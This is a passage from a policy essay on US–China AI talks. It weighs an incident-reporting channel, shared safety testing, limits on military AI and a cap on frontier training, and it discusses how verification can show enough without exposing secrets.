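Without a channel, the estimate would stay at 30 per cent. A reliable channel therefore makes an accident much less alarming when a notice arrives and more alarming when none does. The worst case is a channel that one side trusts too much. If Beijing expects notice of 80 per cent of accidents but American companies find only 40 per cent in time, most accidents will not be reported in time, and Chinese officials will think each of these is probably an attack. The percentages are invented, but the example suggests that each government should tell the other how slow its reporting is likely to be.

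A greedy government could use the channel to disguise attacks. If it passed off 60 per cent of its deliberate operations as accidents, a notice in the first case would lower the estimate only to 24 per cent. The sender can make a notice more convincing by including in it everything the victim needs to expel the agent, since a real attacker would usually want to keep its access.

### What specialists in each country ask for

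American specialists mostly expect modest results. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal is to begin discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September commitments may be close to the most the relationship can support. In his view, China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

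Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in response to Sisson's work on military AI, also favours starting small. Each country would define the sensitive areas in which it will not cooperate, then stop expanding them. The two countries could cooperate on less sensitive matters, such as safety principles and best practices, and keep official channels open during crises. Xiao and Sisson both want specialists to rank the dangers so that governments know which to address first.

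The larger disagreement is over how the talks relate to the rest of the rivalry. Bessent says the understanding on military AI has "nothing to do with competition", and he wants American laboratories to keep their lead. In the Global Times account of the Shenzhen meeting, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, says Washington has to address new sources of friction, including the chip rule it issued three days earlier. Beijing also wants the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI, its foreign ministry said in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

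Each side's approach to talks can confirm the other's suspicions. If Beijing makes safety cooperation conditional on access to chips, Washington may see this as blackmail. Beijing may conclude that safety is a pretext for keeping it behind if Washington asks for cooperation while tightening its chip controls. As a partial solution, suggested by Xiao's proposal, Washington could tell Beijing which controls are not negotiable and promise notice before widening them. Beijing would still object to the controls, but new ones would be less likely to look like a betrayal of the talks.

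The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), argues that US–China AI talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel is useful only after something has gone wrong. This is sensible, but it requires each side to reveal more about its AI.

### Showing enough without showing too much

Katzke and Futerman draw on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who asked why arms control is so rare when arms races waste so much money. They concluded that it is rare because inspection has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it makes the inspected state less safe.

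An agreement that relies on inspection is possible only if the host can safely allow as much transparency as the inspecting state needs. Vaynman and Volpe identified two features of a technology that make this harder, and advanced AI has both. If a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, inspectors have to see more. If the technology is closely integrated with a country's forces and economy, inspectors will see more that the host needs to protect, so the host can safely allow less.

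Mistrust narrows the range of inspections that both sides will accept, because it makes the inspector want to see more and the host willing to show less. A more valuable agreement widens that range, since the host will accept some exposure for a large enough benefit. Better equipment can also widen it. In the 1990s, American, Russian and international experts worked on devices that would measure nuclear material and display only whether it met an agreed standard, without revealing the weapon's design. An equivalent for AI would confirm that a data centre was not running a forbidden training project without revealing what else it was running.

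### Four possible agreements

By Jervis's standard, a state should lose little if the other side cheats on an agreement, but lose a lot if the agreement ends. The table applies this standard to four possible agreements and shows what each would reveal.

| Agreement | Loss if the rival cheats | Loss if it breaks down | What the rival has to see | What that could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel** | Usually small | Small in calm times, large in a crisis | Facts about particular incidents | Software flaws and an agent's abilities |
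| **Shared safety testing** | Small for methods, larger for access to models | Moderate | Tests and some results | The strength of unreleased models and ways to bring out dangerous abilities |
| **Limits on military uses** | Small for nuclear launch decisions, possibly large in conventional combat | Large | Command procedures and software | War plans and weaknesses |
| **Cap on frontier training** | Possibly decisive | Very large if both fear losing control of AI | How companies use the largest data centres | Chip stocks, commercial secrets and military work |

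The incident channel is the easiest of the four agreements to start, because a state that receives a false notice, or none, still has its own defences. It also needs less transparency than the other three, because each notice concerns one event. The channel meets the second part of Jervis's standard less well, since neither government would lose much if an unused channel closed. Weekly exchanges about minor intrusions would give both governments something to lose.

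The United States and China could begin by sharing test methods, then share results, and only much later test each other's unreleased models. Even sharing methods carries risk, because a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may teach the tester how to get that help. Results reveal how capable a model is, and a frightened rival may respond by speeding up. Tests of whether a model escapes its controls or obeys an instruction to stop are safer to share.

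China's open-weight models are a good place to start. Specialists in both countries could download the same model, test it separately and compare their findings. Neither side would have to reveal an unreleased system, and each would learn how far it could rely on the other's tests. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare verification methods. Success with an open model would not prove that either side would report honestly on its secret ones, so neither government should relax its precautions because of such tests.

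Limits on military AI are easy to announce but very hard to verify, because command systems are among each country's closest secrets. The 2024 understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons may not need much verification, because neither side has much reason to break it. A government gains little by letting software decide to launch, and an error could destroy its own country. If its rival secretly broke the promise, doing the same would only add another source of accidental war. A government that feared losing its whole arsenal in a first strike might see more reason to automate the decision, so secure nuclear forces make the promise more reliable.

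Conventional operations are different because speed can win battles. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions and that, without clear limits, commanders on either side could come to rely on machine recommendations under pressure. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says the governments must still decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. An officer who approves a machine's target list in ten seconds might satisfy Bessent's wording. A narrower rule would be more useful, such as one requiring a named commander to authorise any attack on the other country's territory or nuclear command systems and to record the reasons. The other side could not inspect those records in peacetime, but the rule would make each military decide who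 is responsible.

A cap on frontier training could do the most to slow a dangerous race, but a state that complied while its rival cheated might fall permanently behind. Katzke and Futerman think a cap aimed at superintelligence is much more practical than general AI controls. A superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres, which would distinguish it from most civilian work, and the economy could not yet depend on a system nobody had built. They suggest keeping the computers that train such systems apart from those that run military AI, so inspectors at one site would not see the other.

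This is persuasive for a single, separate project, but companies now train general-purpose models that businesses and armed forces soon use, often in data centres that also do other work. A cap on frontier training would therefore expose much more than a ban on one project. Katzke and Futerman also accept that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or get the same results with far fewer chips.

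Imperfect inspection could still detect a long violation. If a secret training run takes six months and inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of noticing it each month, the run has about a 12 per cent chance of finishing undetected. With a 10 per cent monthly chance, this rises to 53 per cent. Early detection also limits how far the honest side falls behind, provided it has kept the staff and chips it needs to restart. Those reserves reduce the harm from being cheated, but the rival may see them as preparation for cheating, so the two sides should state openly in the agreement what each may keep.

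A cap could also look like a trick to both governments. Beijing might see an attempt to keep it in second place, as Moscow did in 1946, and Washington might see a chance for China to catch up. Setting the first limit somewhat above the largest current training runs would require neither to stop immediately and would give them time to test inspections before cheating became very dangerous, though it would do little to reduce risk from systems already in development. Given the present level of trust, governments could start with the incident channel and a written version of the nuclear understanding, then move to tests of open models. They should develop ways to verify a cap now, because they would have no time to do so after a frightening breakthrough.

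### What to watch for in the dialogue

Attending meetings and endorsing human control are cheap talk. How each side behaves when cooperation becomes embarrassing or inconvenient is better evidence of its motives:

| Behaviour by either government | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| It reports an embarrassing accident before the other side finds it | It values avoiding misunderstanding more than secrecy, which moderately favours the spiral model |
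| It reports only accidents that the other side has already found | Little about motive, since its companies may also be slow to report |
| It reports a deliberate intrusion as an accident, or uses details from a notice to attack other systems | It is exploiting cooperation, which favours the deterrence model |
| It refuses an inspection but offers another way to give the same assurance | It fears exposure, which weakly favours the spiral model |
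| It refuses every form of checking, including those that reveal no secrets | It may be planning to cheat, which favours the deterrence model |
| It gains a concession, credits its own threats and threatens to close the channel unless it gets more | It takes concessions for weakness, as the deterrence model predicts |
| It suspends the dialogue after a new restriction and resumes when the restriction eases | Ordinary bargaining, or a spiral if it also adds lasting countermeasures |
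| It uses the channel to ask about a suspicious event before accusing the other side | It is trying to avoid a spiral, though a greedy state might also want to prevent an accidental war |

It is fairer to judge each country by the share of independently discovered incidents it had already reported, and by how long it took to report them, than by the number of notices alone. Chinese incidents are less visible from abroad, so if Washington sends ten notices and Beijing sends two, outsiders may be unable to tell whether China is hiding accidents, has fewer of them, or is failing to detect them.
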